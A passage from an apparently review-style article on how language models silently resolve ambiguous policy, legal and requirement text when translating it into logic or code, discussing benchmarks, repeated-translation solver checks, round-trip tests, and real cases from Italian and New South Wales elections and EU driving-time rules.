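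After the reviewers had corrected the reference formulas, Google's Gemma 4 31B matched them for 74.2% of all FOLIO entries and 82.7% of the unambiguous ones. For MALLS, the figures were 86.0% and 93.9%. This implies that Gemma matched the reference for about 17 of the 49 ambiguous FOLIO entries and 40 of the 51 ambiguous MALLS sentences. The FOLIO figure is hard to interpret because some entries are whole stories of about six sentences, which leaves more room for error. GPT-4 had written many of the MALLS reference formulas, so Gemma's matches there suggest that models often share a default reading. Ambiguity does not explain every failure, however, since the two weaker models did slightly worse on the unambiguous MALLS sentences than on the full sample.

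### Recognising an ambiguity and mentioning it

A model that doesn't report an ambiguity may be unable to recognise it, or may recognise it when asked but not mention it otherwise. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested separately whether models can recognise ambiguity and whether they mention it unprompted, using 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question is "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 productions.

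When Su and Cardie asked ten models whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Many also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of this success came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". When the researchers asked for an answer instead, no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer. A model translating a policy is always given the surrounding text, which might likewise make it less likely to ask for clarification.

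These results do not transfer directly to policies. The questions were mostly missing a detail such as a date or a place, whereas the contractor rule has two grammatical structures. The models also predate 2026. The researchers sorted responses into answers, refusals and clarifying questions. A response that named all three actresses would have counted as an answer, so the 5% covers only clarifying questions and excludes any responses that revealed the ambiguity in another way. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, cites earlier research that similarly found that models can list several interpretations on request but rarely do so on their own. In its example, a user asks for an "efficiency ratio" and receives a figure based on a definition the model chose.

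Brunello and colleagues' audit of FOLIO and MALLS provides some evidence about the first ability in translation into logic. They showed models a sentence with a candidate formula and asked for a verdict of "yes", "no" or "?", where "?" covered both ambiguous sentences and the model's own uncertainty. The formulas that came out of the "?" cases were the least likely to be correct, so the verdict worked as a warning. But the prompt had told the models that ambiguity was a possible answer, and the author cannot tell from a "?" alone what the other reading is.

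Hardly anyone has measured the second ability, mentioning an ambiguity unasked while translating. None of the translation studies above reports how often a model added a note about another reading, and some did not allow one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues restricted most of their models to valid logical formulas, and Danso and colleagues told models in their basic prompt to answer without explanation. The models' silence in these experiments is therefore partly due to the output format, and a policy checker that accepts only formulas would produce the same silence.

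A direct test would be simple. Researchers could ask current models to translate sentences like the contractor rule, leave space for comments, and count how often the models mention the other grouping. They could then ask the same models whether each sentence is ambiguous. The gap between the two results would show how much silent disambiguation comes from not mentioning ambiguities that the model can recognise. (Some translators are designed to report ambiguity, such as Acar and Goldweber's, which returns the undecided cases as a separate formula.)

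### When people choose the same reading

People also settle on one reading, often the one the model chooses. If almost everyone understands a sentence the same way, its author probably meant it that way, and a warning about the alternative would waste the author's time. On this view, a model that follows the common reading is doing what any competent reader does.

The evidence for a common reading is mixed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues asked three people to choose between paraphrases of the two readings for 80 of their sentences, 20 from each of four types. All three agreed on 42 of the 80. The largest Codegen model generally favored the same readings as people, except on the telescope sentences. But people's choices varied with the words in a sentence, while the model usually gave almost the same extreme probability to every sentence of a type. The results for "Every cow saw a dog" call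 for some caution, because paraphrases with "exactly one dog" would make a stronger claim than the formula does. The researchers left out the "and … or" type because they could not phrase its readings fluently, so there is no human comparison for the type that most resembles the contractor rule.

A model's default reading can also differ from people's. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, placed sentences after short stories that fitted one reading or the other, and measured the probability each model assigned to the sentence in each context. For "Every child climbed a tree", six of seven models clearly favoured the reading in which each child has their own tree, as people do. For "A child climbed every tree", people prefer the reading in which one child climbs them all. Four of the models clearly favoured the reading in which each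 tree is climbed by a possibly different child, and the other three showed no clear preference. The models were small and old, the largest with seven billion parameters, so newer ones may behave differently.

People are not always better at asking for clarification, either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared how people and models respond to unclear references, such as "the previous one", in conversations about a shared task. Models sometimes asked about these references immediately, while people did not. People could safely wait because a misunderstanding that matters tends to come up later in the conversation. Batch translation has no later conversation in which that could happen.

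Even a default reading that everyone shares is only evidence of what the author meant, though it can be strong evidence. When that reading is right, the author loses little by not hearing about the alternative. The objection therefore holds for sentences that almost everyone would read the same way, but not for sentences like the 38 on which three people could not agree. It also fails when the author meant the less common reading. That author has the most to gain from a warning, because staff who read the policy will probably make the same choice as the model. With a warning, the author could rewrite the sentence to make the meaning clear to both.

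### From constructed sentences to real policies

These experiments don't show how often a translator picks the wrong reading of a real policy. The test sentences have no intended reading, so researchers can record which reading a model adopts but not whether it is the right one. The experiments also don't show how common ambiguity is in policies, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues made every test sentence ambiguous on purpose and the sentences in MALLS stand alone. In a policy, a definition elsewhere may resolve an ambiguity in a sentence, and a cross-reference may introduce a new one. Comparing repeated translations of real requirements avoids some of these problems. The experiments also leave out the strongest models of 2026, so the zeros from 2023 don't indicate what a current system would do.

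Subject matter also affects which reading people choose. Nothing about cows and dogs favours one reading over the other, but readers know something about the situations that policies cover. In neutral stories, people tend to read "A child climbed every tree" as being about one child. Hardly anyone would read "A doctor must sign every prescription" as requiring the same doctor to sign them all, although the two sentences have the same structure. A preference measured on the first sentence therefore does not reliably predict how a person or a model will read the second. The contractor rule is harder to interpret than either, because a company could sensibly want a manager's approval every time or only when the contractor has not signed.

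## Experiments that translate the same rule repeatedly

A real policy does not come with a list of its possible readings, so nobody can check whether a model has found them all. In repeated translation, researchers have a model translate the same rule several times and use a solver to check whether the formulas are logically equivalent. If they are not, the solver returns a witness, which is a case where the formulas give different results. This method does not require a correct formula for comparison, and it can reveal an ambiguity that no one had noticed.

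### Sixty-four requirements for a dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of their 64 dialysis requirements five times, in separate calls, at a high temperature setting, which makes the model's output vary more. Because every translation used the same fixed variables, a solver could compare the formulas directly. For each pair, the solver searched for a machine state that the first formula allows and the second forbids, and then for the reverse. If neither kind of state exists, the two formulas are equivalent, even if they look different.

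For 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%), repeated translations produced formulas that were not all equivalent. One of these requirements is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid "must be within 33 to 40°C". Some formulas included both endpoints, some excluded both, and some excluded 33 but included 40. The solver identified fluid at exactly 33°C and at exactly 40°C as cases where the formulas gave different results.

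Two other requirements set the volume of air at which the machine must react. The limit is 0.2 mL when the flow is 0 to 200 mL/min, and 0.3 mL when it is 200 to 400 mL/min. The formulas differed on whether these ranges include exactly 200. If both do, the limit has to be 0.2 and 0.3 at once, so the formulas rule out a flow of 200. A consistency check would still pass, because a flow of 100 satisfies both requirements. If neither range includes 200, the machine has no air limit at that flow.

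One flagged requirement, which was not about an endpoint, is that the machine must go into bypass and sound an alarm if a pump runs backwards under certain conditions. Its second sentence adds that the backward volume "shall not exceed 400 mL", a limit that could apply at all times or only under the conditions in the first sentence.

In another experiment, Hall and Eiers found that comparing formulas detects far more faults than checking consistency. They wrote a faulty version of each requirement, with a changed threshold, a weaker trigger or the wrong action, and put these into the specification one at a time. All 64 faulty specifications remained consistent, including one that reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect the dialyzer and sound an alarm when the fluid is too cold. Comparing each faulty formula with the original caught 63 of the 64 faults, and the fixed variables could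 not express the remaining one. But this test used the original formula as its standard. Policy authors have no such standard, and repeated translation only gives them more translations by the same model.

### Ambiguous text or an unstable translator

A split does not prove that the text is ambiguous, because the model may translate clear text inconsistently. One of the twelve flagged requirements contains the phrase "shall put the machine in bypass". Changing only this phrase, to "shall activate bypass mode", ended the disagreement. The two phrases mean much the same in English, so the model had probably matched the first one to different variables on different attempts. The 18.8% figure is therefore not a rate of ambiguity, even for this one document.

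Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026), in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, study questions put to medical databases and separate variation caused by an ambiguous question from variation caused by an unstable model. For example, in "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?", "over 18" may refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis. Their system first lists the possible interpretations in plain language, then generates several answers for each. Differences between the interpretations point to ambiguity, and differences among the answers to a single interpretation point to instability.

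The test used general-knowledge questions whose interpretations were already known. On the questions with the most varied answers in one collection, models were right 56.6% of the time when the answers to each interpretation were fairly stable, and 21.1% of the time when those answers were not.

The same test would work for the contractor rule. One could write an unambiguous sentence for each reading and translate each sentence five times. If each sentence gives the same formula every time but the original wording gives two different formulas, the wording is causing the variation. The test requires a list of readings, which the policy author lacks, and a model asked to write the list may leave one out.

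### Rewriting a rule until the translations agree

When Hall and Eiers's system finds that the translations of a requirement aren't all equivalent, it gives the model a formula for each distinct meaning, along with the solver's witnesses, and instructs it to rewrite the requirement with as few changes as possible. The system then translates the new text five times and repeats the process until all five formulas are equivalent. All twelve requirements reached equivalence. The system doesn't ask anyone what the requirement means during this process, but the user sees the rewritten version afterwards and can edit it.

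Agreement of this kind shows that the new text is clear, at least to that model, but not that it says what the author meant. The model had the old text, the competing formulas and the witnesses, none of which contains the author's intention. The published rewrites show which interpretation the model selected.

| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A pump delivers anticoagulant at the set rate or set volume | It delivers at exactly the set rate, while the patient is connected and delivery is active | Delivery by set volume disappears |
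| The 0.3 mL air limit applies to flows of 200 to 400 mL/min | It applies to flows above 200 and up to 400 mL/min | A flow of exactly 200 gets the stricter 0.2 mL limit |
| A separate sentence limits the backward volume to 400 mL | The limit applies under the same three conditions as the alarm | There is no limit outside those conditions |
| After confirmation of an empty dialyzer, the blood pump cannot be started | It cannot be started or kept running | A pump that is already running has to stop |

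The choice at 200 mL/min may well be sensible, since it is the cautious one. The change to the backward volume is less cautious, because it allows something that one reading of the original did not. The anticoagulant rewrite deletes an option that the original text named, which is more than choosing between readings. An engineer who knows the machine should make all of these decisions.

Automatic rewriting can also make a silent choice harder to discover later. If a translator adopts reading 2 of the contractor rule but leaves the policy unchanged, a careful reader may still question the ambiguous sentence. Once a model has rewritten that sentence to match reading 2, more translations or round-trip checks will only confirm it. The user's final review is a better safeguard when it shows the old sentence, the new one and the witness, because a user who sees only a clear new sentence has little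 reason to object. Hall and Eiers did not test whether reviewers notice such changes.

A system could instead ask the user about these disagreements. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also generates several formulas from one ambiguous requirement, but it then translates them back into prose, finds where they differ and asks the user about that point. In one example, a signal must fall "for the next 30 seconds" after another signal crosses a threshold, and the system asks when the 30 seconds begin. The requirement changes only after the user answers.

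Hall and Eiers also report that all 64 requirements passed a round-trip check. This result is hard to interpret as evidence that the translations were faithful, because the paper doesn't make clear which text was checked. Hall and Eiers write that only clarified requirements reach the main translator, but their analysis of the resulting formulas includes one of the twelve flagged requirements in its original wording. If the check used the clarified text, the model had already removed the ambiguities. If it used the original text, twelve requirements that the model translates inconsistently all passed. Either way, the result doesn't show that the original text had only one meaning.

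In a second round-trip test, 135 of 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers passed at first, and the other nine passed after one repair. The common errors it caught included swapped values and missing "else" branches, which are plain mistranslations.

### Round trips through Texas law

Amrollahi and colleagues ran a larger round-trip study on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas statutes, using Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When the two formulas for a rule were not equivalent, a model identified the first faulty step, repaired it and redid the later steps, up to three times.

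They also needed a measure of meaning that did not depend on the formulas. They compared each original rule with its back-translation using a small language model trained to classify whether one text follows from another. The table counts a rule as drifted if this model classed the two texts as unrelated or contradictory. It shows drift after the repairs.

| Rules and model | Passed before repair | Passed after repair | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
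|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Rules that failed were about twice as likely to have drifted as rules that passed, so a pass is some evidence of a faithful translation. Across all four rows, the repairs raised the share of rules that passed from 57% to 83%, but the number that had drifted fell only from 86 to 80 out of 453. For most of the newly passing rules, the formulas came to agree with each other without any measured improvement in meaning.

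The location of the repairs is part of the explanation. In Claude's runs, the diagnosis traced the error to the original formula in only 25% of the traffic repairs and 32% of the wildlife repairs. The other repairs changed the back-translation or the second formula and left the original formula unchanged. This is correct if the later step caused the error, but it doesn't make the original formula, which the policy author will use, any more faithful.

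The drift measure is noisy, and it probably misses most silent disambiguation. For example, a clear statement of reading 2 would not count as drift, because it neither contradicts the contractor rule nor is unrelated to it.

Amrollahi and colleagues therefore added a small human evaluation. One author, trained in formal methods, compared 25 of Claude's formulas with the original rules without knowing which had passed. The author judged 13 of the 14 passing formulas faithful, and 8 of the 11 failing ones. Each of the other four had one detail wrong but did not distort its rule. In such a small sample, the difference between the passing and failing groups could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that many failures were false alarms caused by an error in a later step. The evaluation could easily miss a silent choice, since a formula for either reading of an ambiguous rule can look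 faithful.

Policy authors may learn more from the failures than from the passes. In at least one of the four combinations of model and statute, 26 rules still failed after every repair method the researchers tried. Some failed because the fixed vocabulary lacked a word they needed. Others contained compound conditions or exceptions, and someone with authority over the text would benefit from rereading those.

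### Strong preferences are the hardest to detect

Five equivalent translations may mean that a sentence has only one reading, or that the model nearly always uses the same one. Suppose a sentence has two readings and each translation independently follows the first with probability *p*. Then *n* translations all follow the first reading with probability p^n and all follow the second with probability (1−p)^n, so the test shows no split with probability p^n + (1−p)^n.

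| Probability of the preferred reading | No split in 5 translations | No split in 20 translations | Translations needed for a 95% chance of a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6% | under 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 299 |

Five translations of a rule reveal most ambiguities when the model produces each reading about equally often, but almost none when it strongly favors one reading. More translations help, but the number needed grows quickly as the less likely reading becomes rarer. A higher temperature may also help by making that reading more common, though it will probably produce more mistranslations too.

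The twelve splits are weak evidence of how many dialysis requirements are ambiguous. Suppose every split came from a real ambiguity with two readings. By the formula, if the model chose its preferred reading with probability 0.8 each time, about 18 ambiguous requirements would produce twelve splits on average. If that probability were 0.95, it would take about 53.

Experiments on question answering suggest that models often strongly prefer one interpretation. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 clear factual questions and made an ambiguous version of each by removing a crucial detail. They tested 16 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty, several of which compare repeated answers. All 16 became worse at identifying bad responses when the ambiguous questions were included. The models usually chose one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence.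 One model's answers to ambiguous questions received lower uncertainty scores than its wrong answers to other questions. As with Su and Cardie's questions, the ambiguity came from a missing detail, so the results may not fully apply to policies.

A strong preference would do little harm if policy authors usually shared it. Suppose that when the model adopts a reading 99% of the time, 99% of authors also mean that reading. Five translations would then agree on the wrong reading for only about 1% of such sentences. For sentences with an 80% preference, the figure would be nearly 7%. On this assumption, the ambiguities that the test misses most often are also the ones least likely to be translated wrongly.

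But the assumption is doubtful because a model's default reading can differ from the one most people choose, as it did for some models with "A child climbed every tree". If a model produces one reading 99% of the time but only 70% of authors mean it, five translations will agree on the wrong reading for about 29% of such sentences. Nobody seems to have measured how closely current models' default readings match what policy writers mean.

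### Comparing different models

Using several models can reveal a preference that would not be visible with only one, if the models' preferences differ. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models each translate ten provisions of European Union law into a tree of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". The models named and divided the conditions differently, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to match those that meant the same thing. A solver then listed the smallest combinations of facts on which two trees gave different verdicts. In about half of the 304 pairs with enough conditions in common, the two trees gave different verdicts on at least one case.

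One of these disagreements concerned the EU's AI Act, which bans systems that infer a person's race from biometric data such as facial images. An exception covers the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired datasets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Four models treated law enforcement as a separate exception, while four others also required the data to be lawfully acquired. The two groups therefore gave opposite answers about whether the ban applies to a system that police use to infer race from faces when nobody has established that the data were lawfully acquired. Legal commentators also disagree about the clause's structure.

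Each of the eight models translated the clause only once, so it is unknown whether any of them would have chosen a different reading on another attempt. If each model strongly prefers one reading, a user who translated the clause five times with the same model would have seen five matching formulas and no sign that the reading was disputed.

The figure of about half is not a rate of ambiguity either. The prompt told the models to draw on their knowledge of EU law instead of just restating the text, which gave them more room to differ, and they received each article without the definitions and guidance that surround it. Some of the disagreements came from plain errors. Under a directive on unfair contract terms, for example, one model required both of two conditions for a term to count as "not individually negotiated", but Vernie and Grabmair say that either is enough.

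Comparing translations cannot reveal a mistake they all share. For the same provision, two of the models took "not individually negotiated" to mean written in advance, although the directive gives that only as one case. The two models in Shashank's gift-card test similarly agreed that the bonus counted towards the load. A commercial service that cross-checks translations from three models could miss shared mistakes in the same way.

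No one knows how often models prefer the same reading of an ambiguous rule, but studies have measured how often they give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice legal question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same developer or with the same basic design, which suggests choosing translators that differ in both. It also found more of this agreement between more accurate models, so a company that upgrades its translators may see them disagree less often even though its policy is just as ambiguous.

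## Laws whose software settled a question the text left open

Laws decide outcomes for real people, unlike the formulas in these experiments, and public bodies have long turned laws into fixed procedures and then into software. Most of the translators were people rather than models, but where the votes or other inputs are public, anyone can apply a second reading of the law to the same data and see who would have won or lost.

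### One clause of the Italian electoral law

In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) wrote a program that follows the Italian electoral law from the votes to the names of the winners, and ran it on the 2022 Chamber of Deputies election under three readings of one clause, which Silvia Crafa of the University of Padua had identified from the text alone.

Of the 400 deputies, 245 win their seats by proportional representation. The law first fixes how many of these seats each party or coalition gets nationally, then spreads them over 27 constituencies, each with a set number of seats. Within a constituency, a party's votes entitle it to a number of seats that usually includes a fraction, such as 1.6. The party gets the whole number, and the leftover seats go to the parties with the largest fractions. The clause bars a party from these leftover seats once it has reached its national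 total, but leaves open when in the count to check this.

- **Sequential reading:** officials finish one constituency before starting the next, and check each party's running total whenever a leftover seat comes up.
- **Two-pass reading:** officials hand out the whole-number seats everywhere first. They then go through the constituencies again for the leftover seats, still checking the running totals.
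- **Official reading:** officials hand out the whole-number seats everywhere, check the totals once, and then hand out all the leftover seats. Some parties may end up with too many, and a repair step in the law moves the surplus to parties that have too few.

An invented country with two parties and two regions shows why the order of the constituencies can matter.

| | Seats | Party X is entitled to | Party Y is entitled to |
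|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| South | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Whole country | 6 | 3.3, rounded to 3 | 2.7, rounded to 3 |

Each party gets one whole seat in each region, which leaves one seat over in each. Under the sequential reading, if the count starts in the North, X takes the leftover seat there because its fraction of 0.6 is larger than Y's 0.4. In the South, X's whole seat then brings it to its national total of three, so the leftover seat goes to Y even though X has the larger fraction. X gets two deputies from the North and one from the South. If the count starts in the South, X gets one from the North and two from the South.

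Under the official reading, neither party has reached three seats when officials check, so X takes both leftover seats and has four in all. The repair step then moves X's leftover seat in the North, which it won with the smaller of its two fractions, to Y. The order of the regions doesn't affect this result. In every case, each party has three seats and each region has three deputies. Only the names of the winners change, so a check of those totals would pass whichever reading the translator had used.

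Before comparing the readings on real votes, Coppola tested the program against the official result. Using the official reading, it reproduced the national division of seats exactly and matched 389 of 391 deputies by name (it leaves out nine seats that other rules govern). It matched all 146 winners of single-member districts, which was easy because they are the candidates with the most votes, and 243 of the 245 deputies in proportional seats. Neither mismatch involves the ambiguous clause. Both are among four seats that the Chamber's elections committee began investigating in July 2025, and for one of them the official minutes give two different sets of percentages for the same lists.

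The sequential and official readings, applied to the same votes with the constituencies in the order of the official worksheets, differ in eight deputies. Four win seats only under the sequential reading and four only under the official one. Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party, would have lost his seat under the sequential reading. Under that reading, a leftover seat in Sardinia goes to a coalition with a fraction of 0.0062 instead of a party with 0.6781, because the party has already reached its national total. Errors in the published vote data are unlikely to explain the eight differences, because all eight remained in each of 200 runs in which Coppola altered the votes by about as much as the published data deviate from the official totals.

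Under the sequential reading, reversing the order of the constituencies replaces six deputies. Coppola also tried 1,000 random orders, which produced 560 different outcomes. In 292 of these orders, one or two seats were left that no rule in the text could fill, and in another 89 the parties' seat totals changed. These figures measure how much the text leaves open, not how likely any result is, since officials would presumably follow some conventional order. Under the official reading, every order Coppola tried gave the same parliament, and Coppola proved that this must happen unless there are ties.

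The two-pass reading left two seats empty even when it followed the worksheets' order. An earlier Italian law prescribed a similar procedure, and after the elections of 1994, 1996 and 2001 officials had to fill seats left empty using a method that was not in the law.

The official reading may be the only one the law allows. The repair step would have no purpose under the two-pass reading, and a result that depends on an arbitrary order fits badly with a constitution that gives every vote equal weight. Coppola accepts that a full legal analysis might well rule out the other readings, and claims only that the text alone does not determine the procedure. So nobody has shown that the wrong people sit in the Italian parliament, but the case shows how much depended on a choice that officials made using manuals and past practice. A model given only the statute would have neither, and Coppola calls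 the sequential reading the most natural one.

### A certified vote count in New South Wales

In Australia, the way official software treated an undefined term probably cost a candidate her seat. *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting* (Conway, Blom and colleagues, 2016) re-examined the state's 2012 local elections. Voters there rank the candidates, and a candidate who reaches a set quota of votes wins a seat. Votes above the quota pass to other candidates according to the voters' next preferences. The legislation seems to intend that only votes from the winner's "last transfer" can be passed on, but it doesn't define the term precisely.

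In the Griffith council election, Paul Rossetto received 79, 0 and 4 votes from other candidates' surpluses in three successive rounds. He then received 99 more when the last-placed candidate was eliminated, which took him over the quota. If the last transfer is the one that took him over, only those 99 votes were available to pass on, but the official software used all 182.

The larger pool favoured Alison Balind over Rina Mercuri, who was otherwise slightly ahead. The count selects surplus votes at random, so Conway and colleagues could only calculate probabilities. Mercuri, who did not get a seat, had about a 91% chance of winning one with the pool of 99 and about 10% with the pool of 182.

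The electoral commission's specification contradicted itself on this point. Its prose limited the pool to votes that had helped the candidate reach the quota, but the pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) in the next section also included votes from earlier rounds. An expert in vote counting had certified that the specification represented the law, and a testing company had certified that the software represented the specification, but neither noticed the contradiction. Conway and colleagues found it only after spending days trying to reconcile their own count with the official one. The software followed the pseudocode, so testing one against the other could not have exposed the problem.

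The commission had previously used different software, and replacing it changed how the state counted votes. In a 2008 election in Gwydir, a candidate received 7 votes from a surplus and then 110 that took him over the quota. That count passed on only the 110, while the 2012 method would have used all 117.

In the original analysis of Griffith, Conway and colleagues write that the software error "probably" affected the outcome. They are not certain of their own count because the legislation is vague and the specification ambiguous. Coppola cites Griffith as a case where the software demonstrably changed the result, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports. The commission did acknowledge and correct an error.

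Griffith is also only partly a case of ambiguity. The legislation left the term undefined, but the prose of the specification had settled this situation, and the pseudocode contradicted it. The same paper has a clearer example, though one that arises less often, in the rule for breaking three-way ties for last place. Conway and colleagues adopted one reasonable interpretation and learned privately that the commission had adopted another. The commission had not published its choice, so a candidate who lost such a tie would not have known that the commission had made one.

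### Which week a night's driving belongs to

Under Article 6.1 of a European Union regulation, lorry drivers may drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours at most twice a week. A digital tachograph in the vehicle records the hours, and software can check them against the rule. Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) chose this rule in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* because it is short and looks simple.

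The regulation defines a week as running from Monday to Sunday, but measures a day's driving from one rest period to the next. A shift that starts on Sunday evening and ends on Monday morning can therefore count in either week. Suppose a driver drives for ten hours on Tuesday, ten on Thursday and ten overnight from Sunday to Monday. If the night shift belongs to the week in which it starts, the driver has used three extensions, one more than the rule allows. If it belongs to the week in which it ends, the driver has complied, but has only one extension left for the new week. If drivers may choose which week the shift counts in, whether this driver complied can depend on how much they drive afterwards.

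Guintchev and colleagues translate the article into Gallina, the language of a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their formula takes a list of one week's daily driving times and requires that none exceed ten hours and at most two exceed nine. A reviewer who compared this with the article would find nothing wrong. But other code must first produce the list, and whoever writes that code decides which week the night shift counts toward. Automated policy checkers have a similar weakness, because a rule can look right while the definition of one of its variables contains the choice.

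The paper cites court cases in Spain, France and Germany about how tachographs apply the regulation. Harm from the question of Sunday night is plausible, but the paper does not trace a fine or an acquittal to it.

Some of the gaps that Guintchev and colleagues find would not be worth reporting to a policy author. They point out that if timekeepers ever removed a second from the end of a Sunday, the moment "24.00" that ends the week would not occur that day. A program that applied the text literally might then extend the week by seven days, which no legislator could have meant. If a translator reported this gap alongside the question about Sunday night, the important question would be easier to overlook.

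### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

Each of these laws had one official translation at a time, so the cases can't show how much independent translators would differ. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, Greg Conti and John Nelson tested this in an experiment, and Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports on its presentation at Stanford. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, they asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, using speeds a sensor had recorded in one car during a commute of about an hour. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, says the programmers were computer science students and the limit was 55 miles per hour.

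A numerical speed limit leaves open what counts as one offence. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how the programmers had to choose between treating every measurement above the limit as a separate offence and treating an unbroken run of such measurements as one. If a sensor measured the speed once a second and the driver stayed above the limit for ten minutes, the first approach would give 600 offences and the second would give one.

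Police officers with speed guns rarely have to answer this question, because they don't measure a car's speed continuously. The rule was clear enough for people to enforce, but became ambiguous in practice when a machine took over. A company that automates an old policy may find similar ambiguities in it, even if its staff have applied the policy for years without a dispute.

Units of time cause similar trouble. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for writing laws as software, and uses a section of US tax law as its main example. The section lets people who sell their main home exclude some of the profit from their income if they owned and lived in it for periods "aggregating 2 years or more" in the previous five years. The language stores lengths of time as numbers of days, so the programmer has to decide how many days make two years. A seller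 with exactly 730 days qualifies if two years means 730 days, but not if it means 731, the length of two calendar years that include a 29 February. The language's designers want programmers to work alongside lawyers, whom they could ask for the answer.

When Merigoux and colleagues translated the rules for French family benefits, they found a bug in the official software. They also note that nearly a million Americans received the wrong pandemic relief payment, or none, because the tax agency had implemented the rules incorrectly. These examples show how much harm faulty official software can do, but they are evidence about ambiguity only if the legal text also supported the result the software gave.

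### Translators who knew and translators who did not

Unconscious disambiguation (never noticing a second meaning) may explain why two certifications in New South Wales missed the problem, but it does not explain the Italian case, where parliamentary documents describe the official procedure.

Conway and colleagues discuss a case from the Australian Capital Territory for comparison. To break a tie for last place, the law there required officials to go back to a round in which all the tied candidates had different totals. With three or more tied candidates, that could mean going back to the start, when all of them had zero. The electoral authority knew this and deliberately departed from the text by having its software go back only to a round in which one of the tied candidates was behind the others.

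People can explain a choice they know they made, as the New South Wales commission did when asked about three-way ties. If they never saw the alternative, asking them to list their assumptions won't reveal the choice. It takes someone else reading the text differently to find it. Researchers found the Griffith error this way when they translated the same rules into their own program and got a different result on the same votes from a real election.

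Both election studies also relied on unusually good public records. Conway and colleagues had voters' full preferences and the official figures for each round, and Coppola had the minutes of the national electoral office. Other decisions are much harder to reconstruct. Digital Government Hub's March 2025 report *AI-Powered Rules as Code* notes that no US government agency publishes the source code it uses to decide who is eligible for benefits.

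The known cases therefore show that a translator's reading of a law can decide who gets a seat, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. Many more may exist that nobody had the data or patience to find. The known cases also probably overstate the damage a typical ambiguity does, because researchers are unlikely to write a paper about one that affected no one.

The questions about leftover seats and Sunday nights come from the texts, so they would also arise if a model did the translating. But an electoral office has manuals, past practice and staff who may remember why they did something, whereas a model has only what its users supply and what it learned in training. Unless someone asks the model to record its choices, nobody may be able to explain them later.

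Language models make a second translation much less work. Conway and colleagues estimate that writing a vote-counting program takes a couple of days, not including proper testing, and Coppola used language models extensively to write and debug the Italian one. But a second translation is less useful if the models share a default reading. It also doesn't provide an official result to check against, which is what made Coppola's program credible. That check exposed three places where the program departed from official procedure, one of which had given a seat in Lombardy to the wrong person. A company translating a new policy has no past results to check against.

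### Models that translate benefit rules and contracts

Studies of models translating law, like the round trips through Texas statutes, mostly examine the formula or program and not the decisions it would produce about people. The report on benefit rules describes experiments at Georgetown University that tested GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on the eligibility rules for SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme. In one, the model filled in a template of rules for three states. It got none of the income and asset limits right when it relied only on its training, but got nearly every rule right when it could search the official policy documents.

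Writing a working program was harder. The researchers gave the model an excerpt from Georgia's policy manual and asked for code that determines whether an applicant has to register for work. They tried a short prompt, a detailed prompt, and a series of prompts that went from a summary to pseudocode to code. The detailed prompt worked best, but its code was only partly correct. In the step-by-step version, the summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register and left out their exemptions. The pseudocode treated every caretaker as exempt, although the policy exempts only those who look after an incapacitated person or a child under six.

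These errors are mistranslations, not choices between readings. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, so its error rate is mainly of historical interest, but the way the errors spread is still relevant. Each step worked from the previous step's output, so the final step could not restore a condition that an earlier step had dropped. If a summary adopted one reading of an ambiguous sentence, that choice would reach the code in the same way.

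The experiment could not have measured silent disambiguation. The detailed prompt's eight steps included instructions on error handling and test cases, but none asked the model to report ambiguous passages. The researchers did not score whether it reported them, and they found it difficult to tell from a finished program whether the model had misunderstood the policy or made a coding error.

Models can also add content that is not in the source. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into logic. Each task paired a clause with a claim and asked whether the claim follows from the clause, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers first relabelled 400 examples from an existing collection, using a solver's strict standard for what follows. In 71 cases, the claim did not follow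 from the clause under this standard, although the original annotators had accepted it. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement follows only if the agreement states that purpose.

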